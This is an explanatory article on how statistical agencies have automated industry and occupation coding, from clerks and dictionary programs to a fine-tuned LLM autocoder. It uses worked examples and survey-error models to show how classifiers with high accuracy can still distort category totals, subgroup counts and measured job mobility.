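# What automated industry and occupation coding teaches about systematic errors in LLM classification

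## What is industry and occupation coding, and what does it share with LLM classification?

Industry and occupation coding turns people's descriptions of their jobs into numbers from an official list. A census form leaves blank lines for these descriptions because hundreds of occupations would not fit on it as checkboxes, so one nurse may write "RN" while others write "nurse" or "reg. nurse". A statistical agency has to give all of these answers the same number before it can report how many registered nurses a country has. Lyberg and Dean (1992), in *Automated Coding of Survey Responses*, define coding more formally as using code numbers to assign each object in a collection (people, households, businesses) to exactly one of a set of non-overlapping categories.

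A large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, does much the same job as industry and occupation coding when it is asked which category in a list a text belongs to. Companies sort complaints this way, and researchers label interview transcripts. People have used LLMs for this for only a few years, but statistical agencies have been automating industry and occupation coding since the 1960s. The agencies have had good reason to study the mistakes, because the coded answers are counted in published totals.

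### From a written answer to two codes

The main source of such data in the United States is the American Community Survey, a household survey that the Census Bureau runs year-round. It has four write-in lines, for the employer's name, the kind of business, the person's main occupation and their most important duties, and a checkbox question about the type of employer. *Questionnaire Text*, from the census and survey data archive IPUMS, gives the 2022 occupation question as "What was this person's main occupation?", with "4th grade teacher" and "entry-level plumber" as examples.

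Suppose a respondent writes "Mercy Hospital", "hospital", "RN" and "helping patients". The industry code is 8191, which *Recent Changes in the Census Industry and Occupation Classification Systems* (Beckhusen, 2020) lists for general hospitals and most specialty hospitals. The occupation code is 3255, registered nurses, in IPUMS's *Occupation Codes*. The answer doesn't include the official job title, so the coder has to know what "RN" stands for. "Helping patients" would fit a nursing assistant or a physician assistant equally well. If Mercy were a psychiatric hospital, the right industry code would be 8192, but the coder couldn't tell that from the word "hospital" alone.

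*From Legacy Autocoders to Large Language Models* (Beckhusen, Laughlin and colleagues, 2026) puts the volume at over 2 million write-ins a year. The system described in *Improving the American Community Survey's Industry and Occupation Autocoding Process* (Zakrzeski, Chen and colleagues, 2024) chose from 271 industry codes and 570 occupation codes.

According to the U.S. Census Bureau, the results help governments enforce laws against employment discrimination, and labor force estimates feed into funding decisions. State and local agencies also use the results. *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) about Industry and Occupation* directs employers who are writing affirmative action plans to a special tabulation of detailed occupations by demographic group. An employer comparing its own electricians with those in the area needs an accurate count for that occupation, so good average accuracy across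 570 occupations is not much help.

### Four kinds of coder

For most of the history of the census, the coder was a clerk with a manual. The US manual is the Alphabetical Indexes, which list over 23,000 industry titles and 33,000 occupation titles with their codes. The clerk looks for the entry that best fits the answer, and some entries carry conditions. Beckhusen explains that "Accountant" has two lines. A respondent with a bachelor's degree or more gets 0800 (accountants and auditors), and one without gets 5120 (bookkeeping, accounting, and auditing clerks). The clerk therefore has to check schooling and type of employer as well as the words of the answer. Hard cases go to the most experienced coders, the "referralists", who may also search the web. Manual coding took more than 300 person-years for Sweden's 1970 census, and Lyberg and Dean report manual error rates of 10% or more for variables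 with hundreds of categories.

Dictionary programs came next. Two of the earliest, by O'Reagan and by Corbett, came from the Census Bureau in 1972. Experts code a sample of answers, and a program searches the sample for words and phrases that nearly always received the same code. These become dictionary entries, and a new answer that matches an entry gets its code. Lyberg and Dean give the example of telephone operators, who get one code if they work for a telephone company and another if they work elsewhere. Suppose 91% of the operators in the sample work elsewhere, and the designer accepts any phrase that received one code at least 90% of the time. Then everyone who writes only "telephone operator" gets the "elsewhere" code. The program miscodes the other 9%, who work for telephone companies, always in the same direction.

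The Automated Industry and Occupation Coding System (AIOCS), which the Census Bureau used for the 1990 census, took its phrases from the clerks' index and added word weights. *Automated Coding Research at the Census Bureau* (Gillman and Appel) describes the procedure. A word weighed more if it pointed to fewer codes, so "plumber" would presumably weigh a lot and "worker" very little. The program took the heaviest word in the answer, found every index phrase that contained it, scored each phrase against the answer and assigned the code of the best one, provided its score passed a minimum. If no phrase did, the program moved on to another word. Creecy, Masand and colleagues (1992) estimated that the 1990 census would bring in 22 million responses and that coding them all by hand would cost about $15 million. AIOCS coded 57% of the industry answers with an error rate of 6.2%, and 37% of the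 occupation answers with an error rate of 11.8%, leaving the rest to clerks.

Clerks coded every case in the American Community Survey until 2012, when the Census Bureau introduced an autocoder, a program that assigns codes without a person deciding each case. *Creating an Automated Industry and Occupation Coding Process* describes how Thompson, Kornbau and Vesely built it from about 1.5 million records that clerks had coded for the 2010 survey. The autocoder combines a dictionary with a statistical model.

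The program splits an answer on the occupation line, such as "WAITER IN RESTAURANT", into "wordbits": the three single words, the two pairs of neighboring words, and the whole answer. In this example, 45 people in the 2010 data had written exactly "WAITER IN RESTAURANT". Clerks had given 35 of these answers (78%) the code 4110, waiters and waitresses. Seven had received 4120, food servers outside restaurants, and three had received 4060, counter attendants. A wordbit entered the dictionary if it occurred at least 30 times (15 times for a whole answer) and at least half of its occurrences had the same code. "WAITER IN RESTAURANT" meets both conditions, so 4110 becomes a proposed code whenever someone writes those words.

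It is a little puzzling that the clerks coded the other ten people as food servers outside a restaurant, when the description was of a waiter in one. Either the clerks had other information, such as the employer's name or the duties, or some of them made a mistake. We can't tell which from the dictionary, because an entry stores only the leading code and its percentage.

Other wordbits in the same person's answers propose codes too, and the proposals can conflict. Some of them come from the industry lines, since certain words there are a strong hint about occupation. (Thompson and colleagues admitted these only if at least 75% of their occurrences had the same code.) To choose among the proposals they used logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome:

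$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b_0 + b_1x_1 + \dots + b_kx_k)}}$$

The program computes this once for each proposed code and picks the code with the highest $\hat{p}$. The $x$'s are facts about the match and the respondent, such as the 78% above, the number of words on the line, or the person's age. The $b$'s are weights that the designers estimated from the 2010 data, where the outcome was 1 if the proposed code agreed with the clerk's code and 0 if not. Thompson and colleagues also tried adding up the percentages for each code. With half of all cases coded, the codes from this simpler method differed from the clerks' codes on 11.69% of occupations, compared with 10.00% for the regression.

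$\hat{p}$ estimates the chance that a clerk would have picked the same code, which is not quite the same as the chance that the code is right. If the highest $\hat{p}$ for a case fell below a cutoff, a clerk coded the case. With this rule, the autocoder assigned about 56% of industry codes and 43% of occupation codes.

Neural networks, which learn from examples by adjusting many internal weights, are the most recent kind of coder to reach production, but Gillman and Appel tested one from a software company in the early 1990s. It coded about as many answers as AIOCS but with much higher error rates. Today's language models have a large advantage over it because they learn from huge amounts of general text before anyone uses them to code jobs. Zakrzeski and colleagues used one to turn every index entry and every answer into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get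 similar vectors. The vector for "firefighter" should then be close to the one for "fireman" and far from the one for "firewood cutter". On 10,449 public write-ins, their method assigned the best code for both industry and occupation 51% of the time, compared with 29% for the existing autocoder. The Bureau later chose a different design, an LLM fine-tuned on clerks' codes, which has been in production since late 2025.

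One can also prompt an LLM to assign codes without first training it on the task. *Streamlining business functions in official statistical production with Machine Learning* (2025) responds to the suggestion that ChatGPT could do the whole job by noting that coding economic activities is hard even for a human expert. In *Automatic Occupational Coding through Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Langezaal, van den Broek and colleagues (2026) prompted an LLM with each job description and relevant entries retrieved from the official coding index. On 36,062 real job descriptions, it matched the experts' four-digit code 42.6% of the time. Human coders agree with one another on only 51–56% of such cases, so the system came fairly close to the practical ceiling.

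### Where the parallel holds

Langezaal and colleagues describe a typical classification prompt. A system prompt tells the model to act as an expert in the field. The rest of the prompt describes the task, gives the text to classify, and specifies a format for the answer, often with some rules for deciding between categories.

Most of this has a counterpart in clerical coding. The category names and definitions in the prompt correspond to the code list and the index, and the input text corresponds to the write-in. The human annotator, who labels a sample of the same texts to check the model, corresponds to the clerk. The rule about accountants and bachelor's degrees could go into a prompt almost unchanged. Both kinds of list also have awkward leftover categories, such as "managers, all other" in the census list and "other" in nearly every list of complaint types.

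Revising category definitions can also change the totals in occupation coding. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Changes to the Alphabetical Index of Occupations* describes a minor revision during the 2020 data year, in which analysts moved some job titles from "supervisors of personal care and service workers" to "personal service managers, all other". The estimate for the supervisors then fell by more than the analysts expected from the pandemic, and the estimate for the managers rose. Part of that shift came from the index revision rather than from people changing jobs. Rewording a label definition in a prompt can similarly change an LLM classifier's totals, even if the items being classified stay the same.

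An important difference is that, in Lyberg and Dean's definition, the category applies to the person, and the write-in is only evidence about that person. A nurse who fills in the form badly is still a nurse, and in principle someone could phone her and ask. Often there is no such fact behind the text an LLM classifies. Whether a comment is hostile depends only on the comment and the definition of "hostile", so it is harder to say what a mistake is. An LLM classifier may also have five categories where the census has 570, which makes it easier to inspect every category, although people do not always do it.

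### Counting the mistakes

The basic tool is the confusion matrix, a table with a row for each true category and a column for each code the coder assigned. In a small example with invented numbers, an autocoder receives 100 answers, 60 from waiters (4110) and 40 from food servers outside restaurants (4120). It sends the cases it is unsure of to a clerk, which is called referral.

| True category | Coded 4110 | Coded 4120 | Referred | Total |
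|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiters (4110) | 48 | 2 | 10 | 60 |
| Food servers (4120) | 12 | 18 | 10 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 20 | 20 | 100 |

The coding rate is the share of cases that the autocoder codes itself, here 80 out of 100. Older papers, including Gillman and Appel's, call it the production rate. The error rate is the share of the autocoder's codes that are wrong, here 14 out of 80, or 17.5%.

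Recall and precision are calculated for one category at a time. Recall is the share of a category's true cases that get its code. The autocoder coded the answers of 50 waiters and gave 48 of them code 4110, so recall for waiters is 96%. Precision is the share of the cases with a given code that really belong there. Of the 60 answers with code 4110, 48 came from waiters, so precision is 80%. For food servers, recall is 60% (18 of 30) and precision is 90% (18 of 20). Recall also depends on how a study treats referred cases. If the ten referred waiters count as misses, recall for waiters drops from 96% to 80%.

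Of the 14 mistakes in this table, 12 code food servers as waiters and only two code waiters as food servers. The 17.5% error rate doesn't show this imbalance.

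## How can a classifier be 95% accurate and still give wrong totals?

A slightly larger example, again with invented numbers, shows more clearly how one-sided mistakes affect totals. Suppose 10,000 texts belong to four categories, with 6,000 in A, 3,000 in B, 900 in C and 100 in D. Two classifiers each code all the texts and make 500 mistakes, so both are 95% accurate.

Most of Classifier 1's mistakes run toward B:

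| True category | Coded A | Coded B | Coded C | Coded D | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5,920 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 6,000 |
| B | 60 | 2,940 | 0 | 0 | 3,000 |
| C | 0 | 300 | 600 | 0 | 900 |
| D | 0 | 60 | 0 | 40 | 100 |
| Coded total | 5,980 | 3,380 | 600 | 40 | 10,000 |

C ends up a third too small and D 60% too small, while B has 380 texts too many. Classifier 2's mistakes offset each other. For every A text that it codes as B there is a B text that it codes as A, and the same goes for B and C and for C and D:

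| True category | Coded A | Coded B | Coded C | Coded D | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5,875 | 125 | 0 | 0 | 6,000 |
| B | 125 | 2,775 | 100 | 0 | 3,000 |
| C | 0 | 100 | 775 | 25 | 900 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 25 | 75 | 100 |
| Coded total | 6,000 | 3,000 | 900 | 100 | 10,000 |

Both classifiers assign the wrong code to 5% of texts, which is their gross error. A category's net error is its coded total minus its true total. For Classifier 1, it is −20 for A, +380 for B, −300 for C and −60 for D. For Classifier 2, it is zero for every category, so the classifier would pass a check that compares only totals, such as a chi-square test.

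Accuracy hides Classifier 1's losses because it is an average of the four recalls, weighted by the size of each category:

$$0.60 \times 98.7\% + 0.30 \times 98.0\% + 0.09 \times 66.7\% + 0.01 \times 40.0\% = 95.0\%$$

Categories A and B contain 90% of the texts, so accuracy depends almost entirely on them. If Classifier 1 coded every D text as B, its accuracy would fall only to 94.6%.

The 2010 US census had large gross errors but almost no net error, although its errors were in counting people rather than coding them. According to the Population Reference Bureau's *Understanding Who Was Missed in the 2010 Census*, the census missed 16 million people. About 10 million erroneous enumerations and 6 million imputed people (records that the Census Bureau filled in statistically) offset these omissions, so the net undercount was 0.01%. Some people concluded from this that the census was very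 accurate. The Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality (2024) considers neither net nor gross accuracy the "correct" measure, since each describes a different aspect of the count.

Clerks' coding errors have mostly looked like Classifier 2's. Lyberg (1986), in *Quality Control of Coding Operations at Statistics Sweden*, gives occupation error rates of 13.5% for Sweden's 1970 census and almost 8% for the 1975 census. Lyberg writes that, in general experience, such errors do little harm to tables of overall statistics because they tend to cancel, but that systematic errors can seriously distort the tables. Lyberg adds that even errors that cancel cause trouble when someone uses the codes for anything other than an overall total.

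### Using the codes to find people

Suppose the 10,000 texts are job descriptions and a researcher wants to interview everyone in D. Classifier 2 gives her a list of 100 people, which is the right number, but 25 of them belong to C, and 25 people who belong to D are missing. She will probably notice the people from C when she interviews them, but to find the missing 25 she would have to contact all 900 people coded C. Classifier 1 would correctly list 40 people and leave out the other 60.

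Lyberg describes a study of lung disease among miners, stone-cutters and house-painters, in which researchers pick their subjects from a census file by occupation code. Removing the people who turn out to have other jobs takes time and money. Lyberg thinks it is much worse that many of the real miners and painters are "hiding in the rest of the file under false code numbers".

The outsiders also distort whatever the study measures. If 20% of the people in D and 4% of those in C had the disease, the rate in Classifier 2's list would be 16% (three quarters of 20% plus one quarter of 4%).

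Even simple counts can be wrong for subgroups when the total is right. Suppose the North has 100 people in C and 80 in D, and the South has 800 in C and 20 in D. Classifier 2 miscodes a quarter of D as C and about 2.8% of C as D. If these rates are the same in both regions, it counts about 63 people in D in the North instead of 80, and about 37 in the South instead of 20. The two errors cancel, so the national total for D is still 100.

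The reason is visible in a formula for the bias in a category's share, which Biemer (2004), in *Simple Response Variance*, gives:

$$\text{bias} = -\theta\pi + \phi(1-\pi)$$

Here $\pi$ is the category's true share, $\theta$ is the chance that a case in the category gets some other code, and $\phi$ is the chance that a case outside it gets the category's code. For C under Classifier 2, $\theta$ is 125/900, or 13.9%, and $\phi$ is 125/9,100, or 1.4%. With $\pi$ at 9%, both terms come to 1.25 percentage points, so the bias is zero. At these error rates, the bias is zero only when the share is 9%. If C doubled to 18% of all texts and the error rates stayed the same, the classifier would report about 16.6%. So totals that are right one year can be wrong a few years later, even if the classifier hasn't changed.

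### Difference rates and the index of inconsistency

The US Census Bureau has long had its own measures for this, based on reinterviews, in which it asks some households the census questions a second time and compares the answers. Its *2010 Census Content Reinterview Survey Evaluation Report* defines the gross difference rate as the percentage of responses that differ between the two interviews. In 2010 the rate ranged from 1.0% for sex to 6.0% for race, and in Puerto Rico it reached 22.2% for race.

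One can also calculate the rate for a single category, with a two-by-two table that sorts every case into "in the category" or "not in the category". For C under Classifier 1, with the true codes in place of the second interview, the table looks like this:

| | Truly C | Not truly C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coded C | 600 (*a*) | 0 (*b*) | 600 |
| Not coded C | 300 (*c*) | 9,100 (*d*) | 9,400 |
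| Total | 900 | 9,100 | 10,000 |

The gross difference rate is the share of cases on which the two sources differ, in either direction:

$$\text{GDR} = \frac{b + c}{n} = \frac{0 + 300}{10{,}000} = 3\%$$

The net difference rate subtracts one direction from the other, so that offsetting errors disappear:

$$\text{NDR} = \frac{b - c}{n} = \frac{0 - 300}{10{,}000} = -3\%$$

The two rates have the same size here because all of the errors run out of C and none run in.

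A gross difference rate of 3% sounds small, but C is only 9% of the texts to begin with. The index of inconsistency adjusts for this. It divides the gross difference rate by the rate one would expect if the two codings had nothing to do with each other and merely had the same totals. With a true share of 0.09 and a coded share of 0.06, that expected rate is 0.09 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.91, or 13.9%:

$$I = \frac{\text{GDR}}{p_1(1-p_2) + p_2(1-p_1)} = \frac{0.03}{0.1392} \approx 0.22$$

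So Classifier 1 makes 22% as many errors on C as a coder who assigned C to 6% of the texts at random. An index of 0 means that the two codings always agree, and an index of 1 means that they agree no more often than they would by chance. Biemer notes that this version of the index equals one minus Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that text labelers often report.

The full set of results for the example is:

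| Category | GDR, Classifier 1 | NDR, Classifier 1 | Index, Classifier 1 | GDR, Classifier 2 | NDR, Classifier 2 | Index, Classifier 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.4% | −0.2% | 0.03 | 2.5% | 0 | 0.05 |
| B | 5.0% | +3.8% | 0.11 | 4.5% | 0 | 0.11 |
| C | 3.0% | −3.0% | 0.22 | 2.5% | 0 | 0.15 |
| D | 0.6% | −0.6% | 0.43 | 0.5% | 0 | 0.25 |

D has the lowest gross difference rate under both classifiers but the highest index, because a rare category can't produce many differences even when the coding is poor. B has an index of 0.11 under both, although one classifier overcounts B by 380 texts and the other gets its total right. The index is useful for finding badly coded categories, but the net difference rate shows whether the total is off.

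In an ordinary reinterview, neither answer is known to be true, so the gross difference rate measures how consistent the answers are rather than how correct they are. Biemer points out that people may remember and repeat their first answer, or misunderstand the question the same way twice. These shared errors make the gross difference rate too low.

A conventional autocoder gives the same text the same code every time. If an agency ran Classifier 1 twice and compared the results, the index would be 0 for every category, but C would still be missing 300 texts. An LLM's answers may vary somewhat between runs, but two runs of one model with one prompt will share most of their mistakes, so high agreement between them is weak evidence that the labels are right.

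### Many clerks and one program

Clerks' mistakes are more likely than a program's to cancel out, and a survey error model published in 1961 by Census Bureau statisticians Morris Hansen, William Hurwitz and Max Bershad can be used to work out by how much. As Lyberg explains, the model covers every step of a survey but can be applied to coding alone. It then splits the expected squared error in a category's share into squared bias, simple coding variance and correlated coding variance.

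Simple coding variance is the part of coding error that would change if someone coded the same cases again. Biemer compares coding each case to tossing its own coin, which lands on "C" with some probability $P$. For a clear-cut case, $P$ is 0 or 1 and the result never changes, while for a vague one $P$ may be 0.5. The variance of one toss is $P(1-P)$, and the simple coding variance $\sigma^2$ is the average of this over all cases. Clerks do behave a bit like this. Lyberg mentions coders who changed more than 10% of their codes when they saw the same material again after a break.

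Correlated coding variance exists because clerks have habits. A clerk who thinks that "helper" always means a laborer will apply this to every helper in her pile, so her errors resemble one another. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the errors in two cases that the same clerk coded, and let each clerk code $m$ of the $n$ cases. The variance of the summed errors is the sum of all the variances and covariances. There are $n$ variances of size $\sigma^2$. Each case also shares its clerk with $m-1$ others, which gives $n(m-1)$ covariances of size $\rho\sigma^2$. Adding these up and dividing by $n^2$, to get from the sum to the share, gives

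$$\text{MSE} = B^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl[1 + \rho(m-1)\bigr]$$

where MSE, the mean squared error, is the expected squared error and $B$ is the bias, meaning the average error over all the clerks whom the agency might have hired. The factor in brackets shows how much the clerks' habits inflate the simple variance.

The inflation can be large even when $\rho$ is tiny. Suppose that clerks as a group have the same error chances for C as Classifier 2, so that C's total is right on average. Then $\sigma^2$ is about 0.023. Suppose also that $\rho$ is 0.01, an invented value. The typical error in C's total of 900 (its standard deviation) depends on how many clerks share the work:

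| Who codes the 10,000 texts | Texts per clerk ($m$) | Inflation factor | Typical error in C's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks without habits ($\rho = 0$) | any | 1 | 15 |
| 100 clerks | 100 | 2 | 21 |
| 10 clerks | 1,000 | 11 | 50 |
| 1 clerk | 10,000 | 101 | 153 |

With 100 clerks, one clerk's tendency to choose C too often partly offsets another's tendency to choose it too rarely, but a single clerk's tendency has no one else's to offset it. Habits that all the clerks share, for instance because of a badly worded manual, are part of $B$, and hiring more clerks does not reduce them.

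An autocoder is like the single clerk. Before an agency picks a program, the error in C's total can be treated as random, with a typical size of about 150. Once the program is in use, it applies the same tendencies to every case, every month. In terms of the model, the correlated variance between clerks has become bias. A larger sample doesn't reduce that bias, since $n$ divides only the variance. If Classifier 1 coded a million texts with the same mix of categories, C's share would still come out as 6% instead of 9%.

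A program that learns from clerks can have this problem even if it is more accurate than they are. Suppose that 78% of the people who write "WAITER IN RESTAURANT" are waiters, the other 22% are food servers, and nothing else in their answers tells them apart. Clerks who guessed in those proportions would be right 66% of the time (0.78² + 0.22²), and their totals would be right on average. A program that always picked the more likely code, as the dictionary did with telephone operators, would be right 78% of the time but would code none of these people as food servers. Always picking the most likely code maximizes accuracy, but it tends to move cases from small categories into large ones. An LLM classifier that gives each text its most probable label has the same tendency.

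On the other hand, one program's systematic errors are easier to study than those of 300 temporary clerks, and an agency can estimate a stable bias and remove it with correction formulas. This is harder with clerks because the error patterns change when the clerks leave.

### Job changes that never happened

Offsetting errors do the most damage in statistics about change. To measure how many people switch occupations, an agency codes the same people at two times and counts those whose code changed. Someone who stays in the same job but gets a wrong code one of those times is counted as having switched.

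Suppose Classifier 2 codes 10,000 people at two interviews, its errors at the two interviews are independent, and nobody changes jobs in between. A person in D gets code D both times with probability 0.75² and code C both times with probability 0.25², so she appears to stay put 62.5% of the time and to move 37.5% of the time. The same calculation for all four categories gives about 930 apparent movers, or 9.3% of people, while the four totals stay the same on average. If 300 people really had moved, there would be roughly 1,200 apparent moves, three quarters of them false.

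(A program that reads exactly the same text twice would not create false moves, but people rarely describe their job in the same words twice.)

In 1965, Olofsson found that only 40% of the recorded changes between major occupation groups in the Swedish Labor Force Survey were real, according to Lyberg's account of the study. The rest were coding errors. For finer, two-digit occupation groups, only 30% were real. For industry, 46% of the changes between major groups and 34% of those between two-digit groups were real. In some categories the errors led to overestimates of change of 100–200%, which would have greatly exaggerated how often Swedes changed jobs.

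The best later evidence comes from a change in the US Current Population Survey, the monthly survey of about 60,000 households behind the official unemployment rate. A household is in the survey for four months, out for eight and then in for another four. Until 1994, interviewers asked about occupation again every month, and coders coded each answer without looking at the previous one. In *Development of the Proposed Revised Current Population Survey* (1991), Rothgeb, Polivka and colleagues reported that about 32% of people got a different three-digit occupation code from one month to the next, and about 16% got a different industry code. An earlier study estimated that only about 9% of people actually changed occupation over two months.

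Cohany, Polivka and Rothgeb's *Revisions in the Current Population Survey Effective January 1994* describes the dependent interviewing that the survey has used since that date. From the second month on, the interviewer asks whether the person's employer and usual duties have changed. If they haven't, the old code carries over.

Carrillo-Tudela, Darougheh and Visschers (2025), in *Confused about Careers?*, found that month-to-month occupational mobility fell by more than 80% when the coding method changed in 1994. Coders still code people independently when they return from the survey's eight-month break. Mobility across that break stayed close to 40% from 1987 to 2002, so the drop came from the new method and not from a change in the labor market. Moscarini and Thomsson (2007), in *Occupational and Job Mobility in the US*, used a different method and estimated that about 3.5% of employed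 men changed occupation in a month. By their calculation, nearly 90% of the monthly changes recorded before 1994 were spurious.

Dependent interviewing also has errors. Rothgeb and colleagues tested two versions before the switch, and both recorded less change than expert coders did, presumably because respondents can easily answer that nothing has changed. Carrying a code forward also preserves any mistake in it, so a nurse miscoded as a physician assistant in January is still coded that way in February. Dependent interviewing removed most of the false changes but did little to correct the totals.

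Carrillo-Tudela and colleagues also used the switch to estimate a confusion matrix without knowing anyone's true occupation. They took the moves that the survey recorded just before 1994 and subtracted the moves of people who, just after it, reported a new employer or new duties. What remained were the apparent moves of people who had stayed in the same job, and these had to be coding errors. Since coders had coded each of these people twice, the pattern reflected the confusion matrix applied twice:

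$$T = \Gamma\,\Gamma$$

$T$ gives the probability of each apparent move between occupations, and $\Gamma$ gives the probability that a worker in one occupation gets the code of another. Taking the matrix square root of $T$ recovers $\Gamma$.

According to these estimates, coders assigned the wrong code about 10% of the time, even with only 13 broad occupation groups. As a result, about 20% of people who stayed in the same occupation appear to have changed, since either of their two codes can be wrong. Coders assigned the right code to 94% of service workers but only 79% of laborers. They recorded 5% of laborers as machine operators but only 0.5% as managers.

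The square root gives a unique answer only under certain assumptions. One, which the economists call "detailed balance", is that coders wrongly move as many people from occupation X to Y as from Y to X, as Classifier 2 does. The method can measure gross error, but it cannot detect a net error like Classifier 1's because it assumes there is none.

Researchers still disagree about the size of the correction. Carrillo-Tudela and colleagues compared people's codes a year apart and put yearly mobility in the 1980s at close to 45% before correction and about 22% after it. *Reconciling Occupational Mobility in the Current Population Survey* (vom Lehn, Ellsworth and Kroff, 2020) arrived at a much lower figure. When interviewers in 2018 asked people about their current job and last year's job in the same interview, 2–5% had changed occupation, depending on how finely one divides occupations. The share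 was 23–45% when coders coded the two jobs independently a year apart. The team estimated that true mobility over 1980–2018 was about 70%, or 2–3 percentage points, higher than the same-interview measure, which implies a rate of roughly 5–7%. Both teams agree that the raw comparison of codes gives a rate that is far too high.

vom Lehn and colleagues found that false changes had become more common over time, and that they were more common among men and among younger, nonwhite and Hispanic workers. Carrillo-Tudela and colleagues think that this could be an effect of occupation, since laborers are especially prone to miscoding and differ from other workers in these characteristics. Either way, a comparison of job mobility between such groups would partly be a comparison of coding errors.

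The false changes can also reverse a research finding. An earlier study, using independently coded data, estimated that workers in occupations exposed to foreign trade lost 12–17% of their wages when they switched occupations. When vom Lehn and colleagues repeated the analysis with a correction for coding error, they found substantial wage gains. In the original data, exposed workers looked more likely than others to switch occupations, but after the correction they were less likely to. Vom Lehn and colleagues doubt that the gains are a real effect of trade, and suggest that some of these workers may have been stuck in their jobs.

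## Do LLM classifiers err more in some categories than in others?

In the few studies that report results by category, LLM classifiers err much more in some categories than in others. The US Census Bureau does not appear to have published error rates by category for its new autocoder, which is probably the most important LLM classifier for official statistics.

### The Census Bureau's LLM autocoder

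The autocoder that the Bureau introduced in 2012 still left around 70% of American Community Survey cases to clerks, partly because a rule sent both of a person's codes to a clerk if either fell short of the cutoff. Beckhusen and colleagues describe two possible replacements. The first, which Zakrzeski and colleagues had tested, was a semantic search that compares an answer's vector with those of the index entries. The second, which the Bureau chose, was a fine-tuned version of Llama, Meta's openly available language model.

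Llama turns a person's write-ins into a vector, $h$. Two output layers, one for industry and one for occupation, both work from this vector. Each layer gives every code on its list a score and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. In the standard design, the formulas are

$$z_j = w_j \cdot h + b_j, \qquad p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

where $z_j$ is the score of code $j$, and $w_j$ and $b_j$ are weights that the program learns in training. The program picks the code with the highest $p_j$ and keeps it if the probability reaches a cutoff of 0.82. It can't invent a code, because the layers have outputs only for codes on the official lists. Since both layers share a vector, an employer that calls itself a hospital makes healthcare occupations more likely, and "registered nurse" makes a healthcare industry more likely.

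The program was trained on 2024 write-ins that clerks had coded. Before it went into production, the Bureau added selected cases from 2023 and further "problematic" cases to the training data. Training used LoRA, which adjusts small add-on matrices, leaves Llama's original weights unchanged, and needs much less computing power.

The coding rate rose from 54% to 70% for industry and from 43% to 68% for occupation. The share of people who get both codes from the program rose from 28% to 52%, which spares the clerks about 500,000 cases a year.

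Beckhusen and colleagues report an error rate of about 6%, the most that the Bureau allows its clerks. The program now assigns industry and occupation codes to roughly a million people a year, so if 6% of the occupation codes are wrong, about 60,000 people are misclassified. Depending on where these errors fall, they could leave all 570 occupation totals almost right or remove most of the workers from several small occupations.

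Beckhusen and colleagues also compared the old and new programs' codes across 15 broad industry groups and 25 occupation groups. This comparison can't show where the mistakes are. The new program codes many people whom the old one left to clerks, so a group's share can grow simply because its members have become easier to code. The comparison also doesn't include the true shares.

There are some signs that results vary by category. The old system needed hand-written rules to correct common misclassifications, and the new one needed the extra "problematic" cases. Beckhusen and colleagues also advise finding ways to raise the coding rate of the most-referred codes, so some codes evidently go to clerks much more often than others. They announced a methodology paper on how the Bureau built the program and how to retrain it, but it doesn't seem to have appeared by early December 2026.

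### Accuracy by occupation

The most detailed results come from OPERAG, a system by Langezaal and colleagues that matched the experts' code for 42.6% of jobs. The jobs came from AsiaLymph, a hospital study of lymphoma in East Asia. Two centers independently coded the original Chinese answers, and a third coder settled disagreements. OPERAG worked from English translations. The codes follow the 1988 International Standard Classification of Occupations (ISCO-88), which sorts 390 detailed occupations into ten major groups.

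The table shows each group's recall, the share of its jobs that got the right four-digit code. CASCOT is an older, non-LLM program that matches job titles against keywords.

| Major group | Share of all jobs | OPERAG | CASCOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers and senior officials | 4.5% | 13.6% | 11.6% |
| Professionals | 7.1% | 69.8% | 46.0% |
| Technicians and associate professionals | 15.0% | 27.8% | 16.0% |
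| Clerks | 9.3% | 38.0% | 17.8% |
| Service and sales workers | 13.0% | 62.3% | 54.5% |
| Skilled farm and fishery workers | 12.9% | 23.3% | 9.6% |
| Craft workers | 11.9% | 45.8% | 27.8% |
| Machine operators and assemblers | 16.7% | 45.2% | 27.9% |
| Elementary occupations | 7.4% | 46.7% | 22.7% |
| Armed forces | 2.1% | 84.4% | not reported |

Excluding the armed forces, both programs did best on professionals and service workers and worst on managers, farm workers and technicians. Two other programs in the comparison, trained on coded data, also did best on professionals and service workers and worst on managers. Much of the unevenness therefore probably comes from the occupations, the way people describe them or the experts' coding habits, and would probably remain with a different kind of program.

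The differences between individual occupations are even larger:

| Experts' code | Share of all jobs | OPERAG agreed | Most common wrong code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary school teachers | 1.1% | 95.1% | Other teaching professionals (1.3%) |
| Medical doctors | 0.8% | 83.5% | Medical assistants (4.8%) |
| Car, taxi and van drivers | 1.7% | 43.2% | Motor vehicle drivers, type unspecified (29.2%) |
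| Typists | 1.6% | 4.8% | Office clerks, type unspecified (42.8%) |
| Crop growers, type unspecified | 7.1% | 3.9% | Field crop and vegetable growers (47.3%) |
| Bookkeepers | 1.7% | 2.3% | Accounting and bookkeeping clerks (55.5%) |
| Directors and chief executives | 2.6% | 2.3% | General managers in wholesale and retail (21.8%) |
| Administrative associate professionals not elsewhere classified | 4.9% | 1.5% | Production managers in manufacturing (16.5%) |

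Unspecified crop growers, directors and administrative associate professionals make up under 15% of the jobs but account for about a quarter of OPERAG's mistakes.

Some of these mistakes are much worse than others. When an answer lacked detail, the experts assigned only a three-digit code, but OPERAG often gave crop growers a more specific one. That hardly matters for counting farmers. But OPERAG also coded 16.6% of the unspecified crop growers as farm laborers, which puts them in a different major group. Similarly, it coded over a third of the administrative associate professionals (about 630 jobs) as managers. The data contained only about 1,620 managers, so OPERAG's total for managers would be far too high unless it also coded many managers as something else.

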